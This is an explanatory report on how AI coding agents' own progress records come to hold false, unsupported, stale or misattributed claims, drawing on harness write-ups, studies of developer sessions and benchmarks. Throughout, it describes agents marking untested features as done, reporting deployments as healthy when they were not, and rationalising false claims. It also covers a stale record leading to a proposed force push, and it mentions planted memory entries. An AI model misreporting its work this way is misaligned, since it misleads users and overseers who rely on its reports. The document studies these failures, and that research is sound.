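# False completion claims and corrupted state in AI agents' own progress notes

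## How an agent's notes carry work from one session to the next

A progress record is a file in which an AI agent writes down what it has done, what it has found to be true and what remains, so that it can continue a long task after losing its working memory. Agents that write software for hours or days depend on such files. A later run of the agent may accept a wrong entry, such as one that lists a feature as finished when the agent never tested it, and build on it. Most of what researchers and companies have published about the problem dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns coding agents.

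### Agents, harnesses and sessions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in repeated steps towards a goal. The model only takes in and produces text. Engineers call the software around it the harness. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a loop in which the harness executes the model's tool calls, records the results and prepares the next input. The harness also starts the agent, supplies its files and decides when to stop. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two harnesses for programming. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, Grootendorst (2026) examined the source code of four open-source harnesses and concluded that the same model placed in each makes four completely different agents.

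Everything a model takes into account at a given step has to fit into its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and its own earlier remarks. By July 2026, windows had grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, sometimes more, according to the blog slhck.info, which still advised against giving a whole project to one run of an agent. One reason is that a long run produces too much text. Osmani (2026) wrote in *Long-running Agents* that even a million tokens fill up, and that no window on the field's roadmap will hold a 24-hour run. The other reason is "context rot": a model gets worse at using information long before the window is full, especially when the detail it needs is surrounded by a lot of other text. Anthropic describes a finite attention budget and recommends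 giving the model the smallest set of useful tokens that will do the job. Agents' notes therefore tend to be short and leave things out.

A session is one run of an agent, starting with an empty context window. The model's weights do not change during a session, so nothing the agent learns in one session is available in the next unless a file contains it and the agent reads that file. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

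When the context window fills, a harness can continue the work in two main ways. In compaction, it replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues with the shortened history. In a context reset, it clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, says the company once relied on resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Rajasekaran then dropped the resets and ran a whole build as one continuous session.

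So part of the machinery of 2025 may already be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that these become outdated as models improve. The need for a written record seems likely to last longer, because a compaction summary is itself a short text that stands in for what happened, and plenty of work outlasts any single session. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, do some work, save information about it and go back to sleep, repeating this indefinitely. (The guide calls each stretch of work a "run" and uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls.) It attributes the new interest in these agents partly to better judgment in the latest models and partly to lower cost.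 On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 percent less on typical workloads.

### Kinds of progress record

Passing the full transcript of every session to the next one is a poor default because it would use too much of the agent's attention budget. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory system for passing work between different coding agents, keeps a complete log of events, but it is designed so that a new agent starts with four much shorter files: a handoff note, a description of the current state, a list of decisions and a list of tasks. The agent looks up portions of the log when it needs them. Other systems divide the material differently, but most of their files fall into a few types.

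The simplest kind of notes is a free-text log, where the agent adds a few lines each session about what it did. Common names are progress.txt and CHANGELOG.md, and Osmani likens both to lab notes. A log is useful for recording the order of events and especially the reasons behind them, which the work itself seldom shows. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an agent that manages a research project's files across many sessions. If the agent reads only the files, it learns what they contain but not why it arranged them that way in an earlier session, or which observations it deliberately put off. It may then classify new material inconsistently or enter the same thing twice. The paper's remedy is a separate log of the agent's reasoning, with a few lines per session.

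A task list holds the steps still to do, each with a status. It is central to the "Ralph loop", a simple script that calls an agent repeatedly. As Osmani describes it, the script takes the next unfinished task from a file such as prd.json, builds a prompt around it, calls the agent, runs tests or other checks, appends what happened to progress.txt, and marks the task as done, failed or blocked. Each round begins with an empty context window, so the two files carry information from one round to the next.

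A feature list can look much like a task list, but its entries describe the product rather than the work. Each entry states something the finished software must do and is marked as passing or failing, so the list serves as both a specification and a record of which features pass. An agent can truthfully tick off the task "write the login form" while the feature "a user can log in" still fails because the form sends its data to the wrong place.

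Memory files hold knowledge that should carry over from one task to the next, such as the project's conventions, commands that work, and mistakes to avoid. They are often named AGENTS.md, which Osmani calls a rolling rulebook, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's advice for scientific computing treats as a plan that the agent edits as it learns. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) also gives each session its own folder of notes, with separate documents for topics such as research findings or the solution to a particular bug. It emphasizes notes about failures, so that later sessions don't waste effort on a problem that an earlier one already encountered.

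Finally, the commit history carries work between sessions. Programmers use git to save successive versions of their files, and each saved version, or commit, has a short message. Git itself determines which lines changed, but the agent writes the message. A commit labelled "fix message sending" is therefore good evidence that certain lines changed, but much weaker evidence that sending messages now works.

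Most progress records mix observation and opinion in the same way, and few separate the two as clearly as the sample handoff note in *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on agents that take over interrupted coding tasks. The first part of that note lists facts from a checkpoint: which source files changed, which test command ran last, and that it ended in a failed assertion (a check inside the test that did not hold). The second part is the previous agent's own account of the problem, what it did, what it was unsure about and what to try next. A successor can easily tell which lines rest on the model's judgment, whereas it has to guess when reading an ordinary progress.txt.

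### Anthropic's set-up of November 2025

For example, the harness that Justin Young described in a November 2025 post for Anthropic combines several of these records in one small system. The test project was a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. According to the post, Opus 4.5 running in a loop would not build a professional-quality web app from a one-line request for such a clone, even with compaction. Anthropic tuned its solution to web development, and only suggested that the lessons might apply to fields such as scientific research or financial modeling.

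The first session gets a special prompt. It asks the model to prepare the ground for all the others, and the model leaves behind:

- init.sh, a script that starts the development server, so that later sessions can run the app without working out how
- claude-progress.txt, a free-text log of what each session has done
- feature_list.json, the list of everything the finished app must do
- a first git commit, which shows what files the session added

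The feature list is the most substantial of these. The user supplied only a brief request, and the model expanded it into more than 200 features, among them that a user can open a new chat, type a question, press enter and see a reply. Every feature starts out as failing. That choice of default matters, since a feature that no session has touched then counts as missing, and an agent has to make a deliberate edit before it counts as present. The file is in JSON, a strict text format made up of named fields. The sample entry in Anthropic's post has four of them:

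| Field | Content in the sample entry | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| category | "functional" | The type of requirement; this one concerns what the app does |
| description | "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" | The behavior a user should see |
| steps | Go to the main screen; click the button; confirm that a new conversation begins; look for the welcome state in the chat area; find the conversation in the sidebar | A test procedure that follows the path of a user |
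| passes | false | The current verdict: true if the feature works, false if it does not |

The description and steps define what "working" means before any code exists. The steps amount to an end-to-end test, which uses the finished product as a user would, whereas a narrower test might only confirm that a function returns the right value. In later sessions, the agent is supposed to change only the last field.

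That last field can hold only true or false, and the entry has no other field for the date of the test, the version of the code or what the agent saw on the screen. The entry therefore lacks provenance, the information about where it came from and what observation supports it. An agent that clicked through all five steps in a browser would leave the same entry as one that glanced at the code and thought it looked right.

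Every later session starts with a different prompt, which contains instructions to make progress on one feature at a time. Suppose the agent takes up the New Chat entry. It reads the notes, tries out the basic functions and writes the code behind the button, then opens the app in a browser and goes through the steps. If the new conversation appears where it should, the agent changes "false" to "true". It then commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to claude-progress.txt. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave the code ready for a developer to build on straight away, with no major bugs and with decent documentation. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use git to return to an earlier version that worked. In the next session, the agent sees "true" beside New Chat and picks something else from the list.

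### The agent as its own record-keeper

Anthropic's post calls the first session the "initializer agent" and the later ones the "coding agent", but a footnote explains that the two differ only in their opening prompt. The system prompt, the tools and the rest of the harness are identical. The same agent therefore does the work, judges whether it succeeded and writes the record that the next session reads. Anthropic's later article on harness design gives some reason for concern about the judging, because Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when its quality is plainly mediocre.

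More recent systems organize note-taking differently but still depend on what the working agent writes. The startup instructions in *StateHarness* (2026), a system from October for tracking a changing project, have the working agent initialize the task record and replace the entry for its current focus whenever the subproblem or hypothesis changes. Confucius Code Agent uses a separate note-taking agent, but that agent distills its notes from the first agent's trajectory, so a mistaken remark there can still end up in the notes. The successor is in a weaker position than an engineer coming on shift, who can usually phone a colleague. It can inspect the code, rerun tests or search an old transcript if the harness has kept one, but these checks take time and tokens, and saving both was a large part of the reason for keeping notes.

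Such a record can go wrong in three main ways. An agent may mark unfinished or untested work as done. It may record a mistaken belief, such as a wrong guess about the cause of a bug, as fact. Or it may change or delete a requirement, so the list can look complete even though the product lacks something the user asked for.

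## What makes a progress record false

Suppose the New Chat entry in Anthropic's feature list is marked "true", and a later session finds that the button does nothing. The entry is clearly wrong now, but it may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right until another session changed the code. Papers on the subject use different names for such defects. Most of them fall into four groups:

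| Defect | How the New Chat entry could come to have it |
|---|---|
| False when written | The button did not work when the agent marked it as passing |
| Unsupported | The agent read the code but never clicked the button, which may or may not work |
| Stale | The button passed all five test steps, and a later session broke it |
| True of something else | The button passed on a branch (a separate line of development) that nobody merged into the main code |

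### The four defects

An entry is false when written if it does not match the state of the work at the time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies one common form, "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the actual state of the system shows otherwise. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database has no record of the refund. Smaller errors can get into a progress record too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted a problem. In one session, an agent added four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when there were actually 10. The agent corrected the figure in the project's STATE.md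 file only after the user asked about the jump.

An unsupported claim goes beyond the evidence the agent had. Another agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The line it kept showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but Biome can print that line alongside errors, and a later run found a formatting error. If there had been no error, the report would have been true but still unsupported. Yang and colleagues note that a gap in the support does not by itself show that a claim is false.

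The researchers don't require a direct observation for every claim, however. One agent installed a project's packages with the command `npm install` and reported, without checking, that this had created a file called `package-lock.json`. They accepted the claim because the file was absent before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates it. Their automated detector flagged the claim, so there is some room for disagreement about how much support is enough. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on errors in stored memories, separates entries with no basis in the conversation from inferences that stretch loosely related evidence.

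*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, uses "unsupported" more narrowly, only for final reports that the records contradict. A claim that the records neither confirm nor contradict would not count, so the paper's figures are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

A stale entry was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation from a file, database or other source as stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the source again would give a different result. In the paper's example, an agent reads in a shop's configuration file that free shipping starts at 100. Someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then wrongly answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. A progress record entry that repeats the old threshold would go stale in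 the same way.

Taken literally, this definition makes a reading of a whole file stale after any edit, even one unrelated to shipping. The software that Liu and colleagues built therefore tracks which lines the agent read and ignores edits elsewhere in the file. But changes elsewhere sometimes matter. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from personal assistants. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, which gives the user's home city a new value. Another user cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention commuting, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle trips. Software has many dependencies like this. For example, a change to the login code can break New Chat even if nobody edits the code for New Chat or its entry in the list.

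An entry can go stale even if it cites its source correctly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes a stored memory that prohibits repeating a certain discount. The memory links to a record from day 31, which reported that the discount had hurt customer retention. On day 68, a newer record withdraws the prohibition. The link still correctly identifies where the memory came from, but the memory is out of date. Nakayashiki therefore defines staleness by comparing the memory's content with the current record, without considering the link.

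Finally, an entry can apply a fact about one thing to another. One of the agents that Yang and colleagues studied pushed a fix to a branch and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project). That pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merged code did not contain it. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the previous version. For these cases, Jarmak (2026) proposes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of how to run such systems, that a test result or retrieved fact is valid only for the version it came from.

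Some mix-ups about branches fall outside this group. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Yang and colleagues class this as overstated completeness because the agent had not delivered what the user asked for, so in the terms used here its report was false when written.

### A formal definition

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, go further and define when a defective record causes a failure. They treat each record as a group of five items:

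`r = (k, v, τ, σ, π)`

The main example is a coding agent whose notes list a branch as unprotected. The paper's illustration shows only the key and the value, so the last three rows below are plausible contents for the other items.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Key: which fact the record is about | branch_is_protected |
| v | Value: what the record gives as the answer | false |
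| τ (tau) | Time: when the record dates from and how fresh it is | The day the agent looked up the setting |
| σ (sigma) | Scope: where the record applies | One branch of one repository |
| π (pi) | Provenance and authority: where the value came from and whether that source can settle the matter | The settings page of the service that hosts the code |

An entry in Anthropic's feature list has the equivalent of a key and a value, but nothing for the other three.

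A record is defective if its value is wrong or if it does not apply to the present task. In symbols:

`D(r̂, T) = 1 if v(r̂) ≠ v(r*) or A(r̂, T) = 0; otherwise D(r̂, T) = 0`

Here `r̂` is the record the agent retrieved, `r*` is the authoritative and currently valid record of the same fact, and `T` is the task. `A` is 1 if the retrieved record's scope and authority cover the task, and 0 otherwise. The comparison is between meanings, so different wording alone does not make a record defective.

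This definition covers false and stale entries without distinguishing between them. It also covers an accurate fact about the wrong branch, since that record does not apply to the task. Time and provenance help in judging a record, but a missing source doesn't make a correct value wrong.

Researchers who already know the answer can compare an agent's record with the valid record `r*`. An agent resuming work has no copy of `r*`, so it has to look for evidence. If the record concerns a requirement, the authority is presumably whoever set that requirement. An agent that weakens a requirement and then meets the weaker version would still have a defective record.

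Many defective records do no harm because nothing depends on them. Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if removing or changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the agent's next action:

`P(T, I(S)) ≠ a`

S is all the records the agent retrieved, and I(S) is the same collection with this one record removed or altered. P is the planner, which chooses the agent's actions, and a is the action it originally proposed. A correct record can also be decision-critical. Because a model may choose differently in two identical runs, the comparison has to allow for chance variation.

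A failure caused by the record then requires three things at once:

`D(r̂, T) = 1 and â ≠ a* and J(o(â)) = 0`

The agent takes action â when it has the defective record and would take `a*` if it had the valid one instead. The outcome of â is o(â). J scores this outcome by multiplying values that are each 0 or 1. One value is 1 if the agent achieved the goal, and there is another for each safety rule, which is 1 if the rule held. J is 0 if any value is 0, so an agent that finishes the task but breaks a rule still scores 0.

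### The branch-protection example

A force push replaces a branch's history on the server and can erase other people's work. Project owners can forbid force pushes by protecting the branch. In the example from Peng and colleagues, the agent's record still reads `branch_is_protected = false`, although the branch is now protected.

The record is defective because it holds the value false when the valid value is true. This error also changes the agent's action from opening a pull request to proposing a force push. The force push has a bad outcome because it breaks the project's rule, so one of the factors in J is zero. If the server refuses the push, no history is lost, but J is still zero unless the agent finds another way to finish the task.

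Small changes to the story show why the definition needs all three conditions. If the task is only to correct a spelling mistake in a local file, the record is just as wrong but probably doesn't affect what the agent does. If the agent would force-push even after reading that the branch is protected, the result is bad, but the old record did not cause it. If the record instead listed an open branch as protected, the agent might open an unnecessary pull request and still complete the task properly.

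The definition therefore separates a wrong record from the damage it does. In the paper's tests, corrupting one record cut the share of correct and safe outcomes from 80.7 to 38.7 percent. Under this definition, a project can also accumulate defective entries for weeks without any failure until a task depends on one of them.

### Hard cases

If an agent marks a feature as passing without testing it, and the feature works, whether the entry is false depends on what "passes" means. If it means "this feature works", the entry is true but unsupported, and Peng and colleagues' test would find no error in its value. If it means "an agent carried out the listed steps and they succeeded", the entry was false when written, because no agent did so. Anthropic's format allows both readings, though the second would be more useful to a later session.

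Testing an earlier version does not show that the final version works. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports for both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

A feature that passed its test and broke later is a simpler case. The entry is stale, but the agent made no mistake in writing it. It would still have been better to write "passed all five steps at this commit", which stays true after the code changes, than "passes", which can become false.

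Tests against a mock, a stand-in that imitates another piece of software, are harder to classify. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested it with a mock client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it in OpenCode. The test result was accurate, but the claim about OpenCode was unsupported and turned out to be false. Yang and colleagues group it with claims that treat an intermediate result as proof that something works. It also resembles a fact attached to the wrong thing, since the successful start happened in the mock environment. They suggest reporting the mock test and listing startup in OpenCode as unchecked. The word "should" gave the original report some caution, which would be lost in a feature list.

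Jarmak retells a practitioner's story about an agent that resumed a task with a nearly completed checklist and a clean worktree, meaning a working copy of the project with no uncommitted changes. The agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, but neither this attempt nor the earlier one had changed anything. A worktree is clean when all the work has been committed, but also when none has been done. The story is an anecdote, though Jarmak considers the sequence plausible and easy to reproduce. The completion claim was false when written because it was about the repository, which had not changed. The claim did agree with everything in the agent's context, which helps explain how an agent could make it without lying.

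### False records, lies and planted entries

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something false that the speaker does not believe. They usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so a mistake is neither. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to language models. In its terms, a model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. The paper takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie.

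A progress record contains only the agent's statements. Examining the work can show that an entry is false, and examining what the agent did can show that it is unsupported. Showing that it is dishonest also requires evidence of what the model believed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model believes. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, likewise exclude ordinary errors and do not treat a contradiction as sufficient evidence of deception.

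Some definitions leave intent out. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception as any signal from an AI system that leads someone to a false belief and an action that benefits the system. By that standard, a false "done" might count as deception if it earned the agent a reward, whatever the model believed. Advani's "false success" doesn't require a benefit either. Its opposite is "honest failure", in which an agent acknowledges that it did not complete the task, and "honest" describes only the agent's report. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) call it an execution hallucination when an agent claims to have completed a step that it did not complete, and a memorization hallucination when an agent relies on outdated or fabricated memories without checking them. One agent can therefore write a note containing an execution hallucination, and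 its successor can commit a memorization hallucination by relying on that note unchecked.

Even a model's written reasoning may not show whether it lied. *Trilemma* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Among agents running open-weight models, which anyone can download, 41 made false claims, and 20 of these acknowledged the problem in their reasoning. In 18 of the 20 cases the agent then argued its doubt away, and in 12 it came to treat the false claim as true. An agent that did this before updating its notes might record a falsehood it no longer doubted.

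Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, which is a security problem with its own defenses. Peng and colleagues point out that the failures they study need no attacker. A check for tampering would find nothing wrong with the old branch record, since it could be unaltered and come from a trusted source.

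## Work marked as done that was not finished or tested

In the claude.ai project of November 2025, Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. According to Anthropic, it would change the code and even run unit tests, which check one small part of a program in isolation, or send requests to the development server with the command-line tool curl. It could still miss that the feature did not work from end to end. For example, a server may answer a curl request correctly even though the button that should send it does nothing.

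Claude did much better once Anthropic gave it a browser automation tool and explicitly told it to test as a human user would. It then found bugs that were not obvious from the code. But it could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. An agent could therefore test a feature end to end in good faith and still miss a bug.

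Anthropic also found that after earlier sessions had built some features, an agent in a later session would see the progress and declare the whole project done. This can happen even if no earlier session wrote anything false. Missing notes can also cause it. Some sessions ran out of context in the middle of a feature and left it half-built and undocumented, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. The feature list was partly a response to this problem, since an agent that sees 200 entries marked as failing is unlikely to conclude that the project is finished.

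Anthropic did not say how often either failure occurred. In a later article on harness design, it said that applications from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them. For comparison, it had a single agent build a program for making video games. The characters appeared on the screen, but the game did not respond to input. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing visible pointed to the fault.

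### Complaints from developers

The largest set of figures comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for which Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 ordinary programming sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to something it had done. The model proposed 29,896 episodes and, in a second pass, discarded almost half because the conversation did not support them. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93 percent of those they reviewed to be genuine.

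GPT-5.4 also labelled the episodes by type, and it classed 22.6 percent, or about 3,600, as inaccurate self-reporting, meaning the agent misreported the status of its own work. Only violations of a developer's constraints and misreadings of a developer's intent were more common. Of the self-reporting episodes, 27.6 percent were also labelled as constraint violations, for example because the agent reported that it had met a condition when the evidence showed otherwise.

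One developer asked an agent to go through task 211 item by item and confirm that everything was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the code, run checks, and found 10 of 10 tasks in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no `extra_ips` column. Explicitly asking for verification therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will test the right thing. The agent may have done all ten tasks as written, with the missing column left off the list.

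These percentages are shares of complaints. They don't show how many of the agents' reports were false, because Tang and colleagues could not count false claims that nobody challenged.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting rose as a share of all the episodes developers complained about. The share rose in both code editors and command-line tools, but the rise is statistically significant only when the two are combined. Command-line sessions had a higher share (26.7 percent, against 20.4 percent in editors) and made up more of the data in later months, so the changing mix may account for part of the rise. The total number of episodes per user message fell, so agents may have made fewer false reports per message even though the share rose.

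### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had classed as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions that also supplied 5,785 of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' larger study. Because the two papers' data overlap, they are not independent evidence.

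This selection produced 395 claims. For 56 of them, the records did not show what state the work was in. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes. Their average agreement was 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Wrong number or statistic | 11 |
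| | Wrong account of which actions the agent took | 13 |
| | Wrong or unestablished result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributing evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong feature, service or other object | 13 |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| Overstating task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Work called complete although a required part was missing | 110 |
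| | Behavior promised under a condition that the code did not handle | 71 |
| | An intermediate result taken as proof that something works | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | A possible cause presented as established | 25 |
| | An incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the last column adds up to more than 339.

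Some claims that overstated success came with real edits and passing checks. One developer wanted a form to offer domains in a dropdown menu. The agent updated the form and the server code, built the program successfully and reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The new default had no effect because the page sent its own limit of 100 with every search. The agent had not checked whether the program used the new default.

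The 69.3 percent figure covers only claims that a user challenged and an agent admitted were wrong. Users readily notice when a supposedly finished feature fails, because they try to use it. They are probably less likely to notice a wrong explanation of a bug that has gone away. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of these 339.

### Three cases

The agent that reported "Done" after passing 225 tests had merged the changes for a pull request but pushed the result to the wrong branch. The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, while the agent had created a new branch in the main repository. The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It eventually discovered the fork and pushed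 the merged code there. A final check showed that the pull request pointed to the right commit and was ready to merge.

The 225 tests were good evidence about the code, but they didn't check whether it was in the pull request the user had asked the agent to update. If the agent had looked at the pull request before reporting, it would have seen that the update was not there yet.

In the "deployed and healthy" case, the agent's report on a fix to a production service relied on a healthy result that listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. Checking only whether the service was up would have missed the error. Catching it required comparing the commit in the health result with the one that contained the fix.

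The agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode that had been hanging. The rebuilt plugin started quickly in a test with a mock client, and the agent then assured the user that it would no longer hang and asked them to try again, but it hung again. The test had not used OpenCode's actual services, so it could not show whether the plugin would start alongside them.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a database repair. A user reported errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables when the program started, and claimed this ensured they would exist before anything tried to use them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The program had been calling the code, but no tables were created.

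### How common such claims are and what they cost

To estimate how often reports contain false or unsupported claims without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the output of the agent's tools, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 percent. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

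A report counted toward the 37 percent if it contained a single unfaithful claim, even about a detail, so the figure does not mean that 37 percent of the agents falsely reported a task as finished. One agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. The proportion of individual claims that were unfaithful was lower. The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues give for their automated detector imply that it was about one in five among the 2,356 claims used to test the detector.

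The figure may be too low in other ways. The researchers did not call a claim unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. They also kept all 435 reports in the total, even though they could not settle every claim and may have missed some. A stricter standard that let an agent mark a feature as passing only after carrying out the listed steps would probably produce more failures.

The sample also limits how far the result applies. SWE-chat contains sessions from early adopters who work in public repositories and chose to publish their logs, and companies with private code may work differently. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may be missing, which would leave out some of the worst failures. Yang and colleagues present 37.24 percent as a finding about these 435 reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

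When users challenged a false claim, correcting it took 4.29 further user messages on average, with a median of 3. The agent's recorded working time had a median of 5.57 minutes, but a few long cases raised the average to 12.71, and the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they exclude much of the time people spent reading, testing and deciding what to write.

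Users also seemed unhappier. Yang and colleagues classed 40.28 percent of the users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90 percent of messages from other sessions. The difference shrank but remained when they left out each user's first objection. The false reports may not have caused all of the dissatisfaction, since people also get annoyed when software doesn't work.

All these harms were measured in cases where someone noticed the problem. If nobody notices, the conversation contains no correction to measure, and any harm comes later.

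### Tests with a known outcome

In a benchmark, researchers can check an agent's claim without relying on a user to notice errors. Advani studied false success on tau2-bench, in which agents deal with customers, and AppWorld, in which they operate simulated apps. Software determined whether each task had succeeded, and Advani compared the result with the agent's closing statement or with a status field the agent had filled in. The status field is especially relevant here because it resembles the mark in a feature list. As Yang and colleagues point out, this comparison can show that an agent wrongly claimed success, but it misses other errors, such as when an agent completes a task but misdescribes what it did.

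*AgentSWE*, in which coding agents build other agents, used a narrower test. The researchers compared each builder's final report with its actions, the finished program and the feedback it had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and none admitted partial failure.

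That is about 15 percent of the reports. The agents built from scratch were mostly poor, averaging 11.2 out of 100 on test cases that the builders had not seen. In eleven runs, the builder reached at least 90 on the few cases it could see, but the finished agent averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder could therefore report its visible score accurately and still badly mislead readers about how well the program worked. Checking a report only against the builder's own records would not reveal this.

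The agents the builders delivered also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs where a builder delivered changes to an existing product, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One of these agents was supposed to produce five categories of output, but it left four empty on every hidden test case and still declared its run complete.

### Final reports on long programming tasks

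*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides the most useful figures for judging how reliable a "done" report is, because it examines reports on both successful and failed work. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. Each step is a large request, such as upgrading an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.3 to 5.4, and the agent has two to four hours to complete it. The agent starts each step with the code it left from the previous one. When the agent stops, a program it cannot see tests the result.

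Nine models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it passed every step of a task in only 18.5 percent of its attempts. It passed 56.8 percent of individual steps.

The researchers then sampled 2,157 steps, with 140 to 143 failed steps and 91 to 100 passed steps for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages from each step and sorted them into one of four groups, without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. When the researchers had 209 of the steps labelled again, the labels matched in 94.5 percent of comparisons. They weighted the results by how often each model passed and failed.

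In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In 26 percent, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. It gave no final report in 19 percent and cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in 3 percent. Among passed steps, the agent reported completion and named no failing check or missing requirement in 73 percent.

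Opus 5.5 reported problems in 68 percent of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52 percent, while no other model did so in more than 37 percent. A combined figure for all nine models is therefore a poor guide to any particular one.

"Failed" also has a strict meaning here. Most steps had to pass every check, and steps that required speeding up a program also had to beat the researchers' own solution. Of the speed-up steps that failed, 88.2 percent gave correct output but were not fast enough. Some of the false completion reports therefore described working code that was too slow to pass, which a user might still have found acceptable.

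### How much a "done" report is worth

Suppose that 100 steps succeed and 100 fail. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues found, 73 of the successful steps and 52 of the failed ones end with a report of completion that names no shortcoming. Of these 125 reports, 73 are correct, so a reader who sees one should raise their estimate that the step succeeded from 50 percent to about 58 percent.

For any starting probability p, the calculation is:

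`P(success | "done") = 0.73p / (0.73p + 0.52(1 − p))`

| Chance of success before reading the report | Chance after reading it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 93% |

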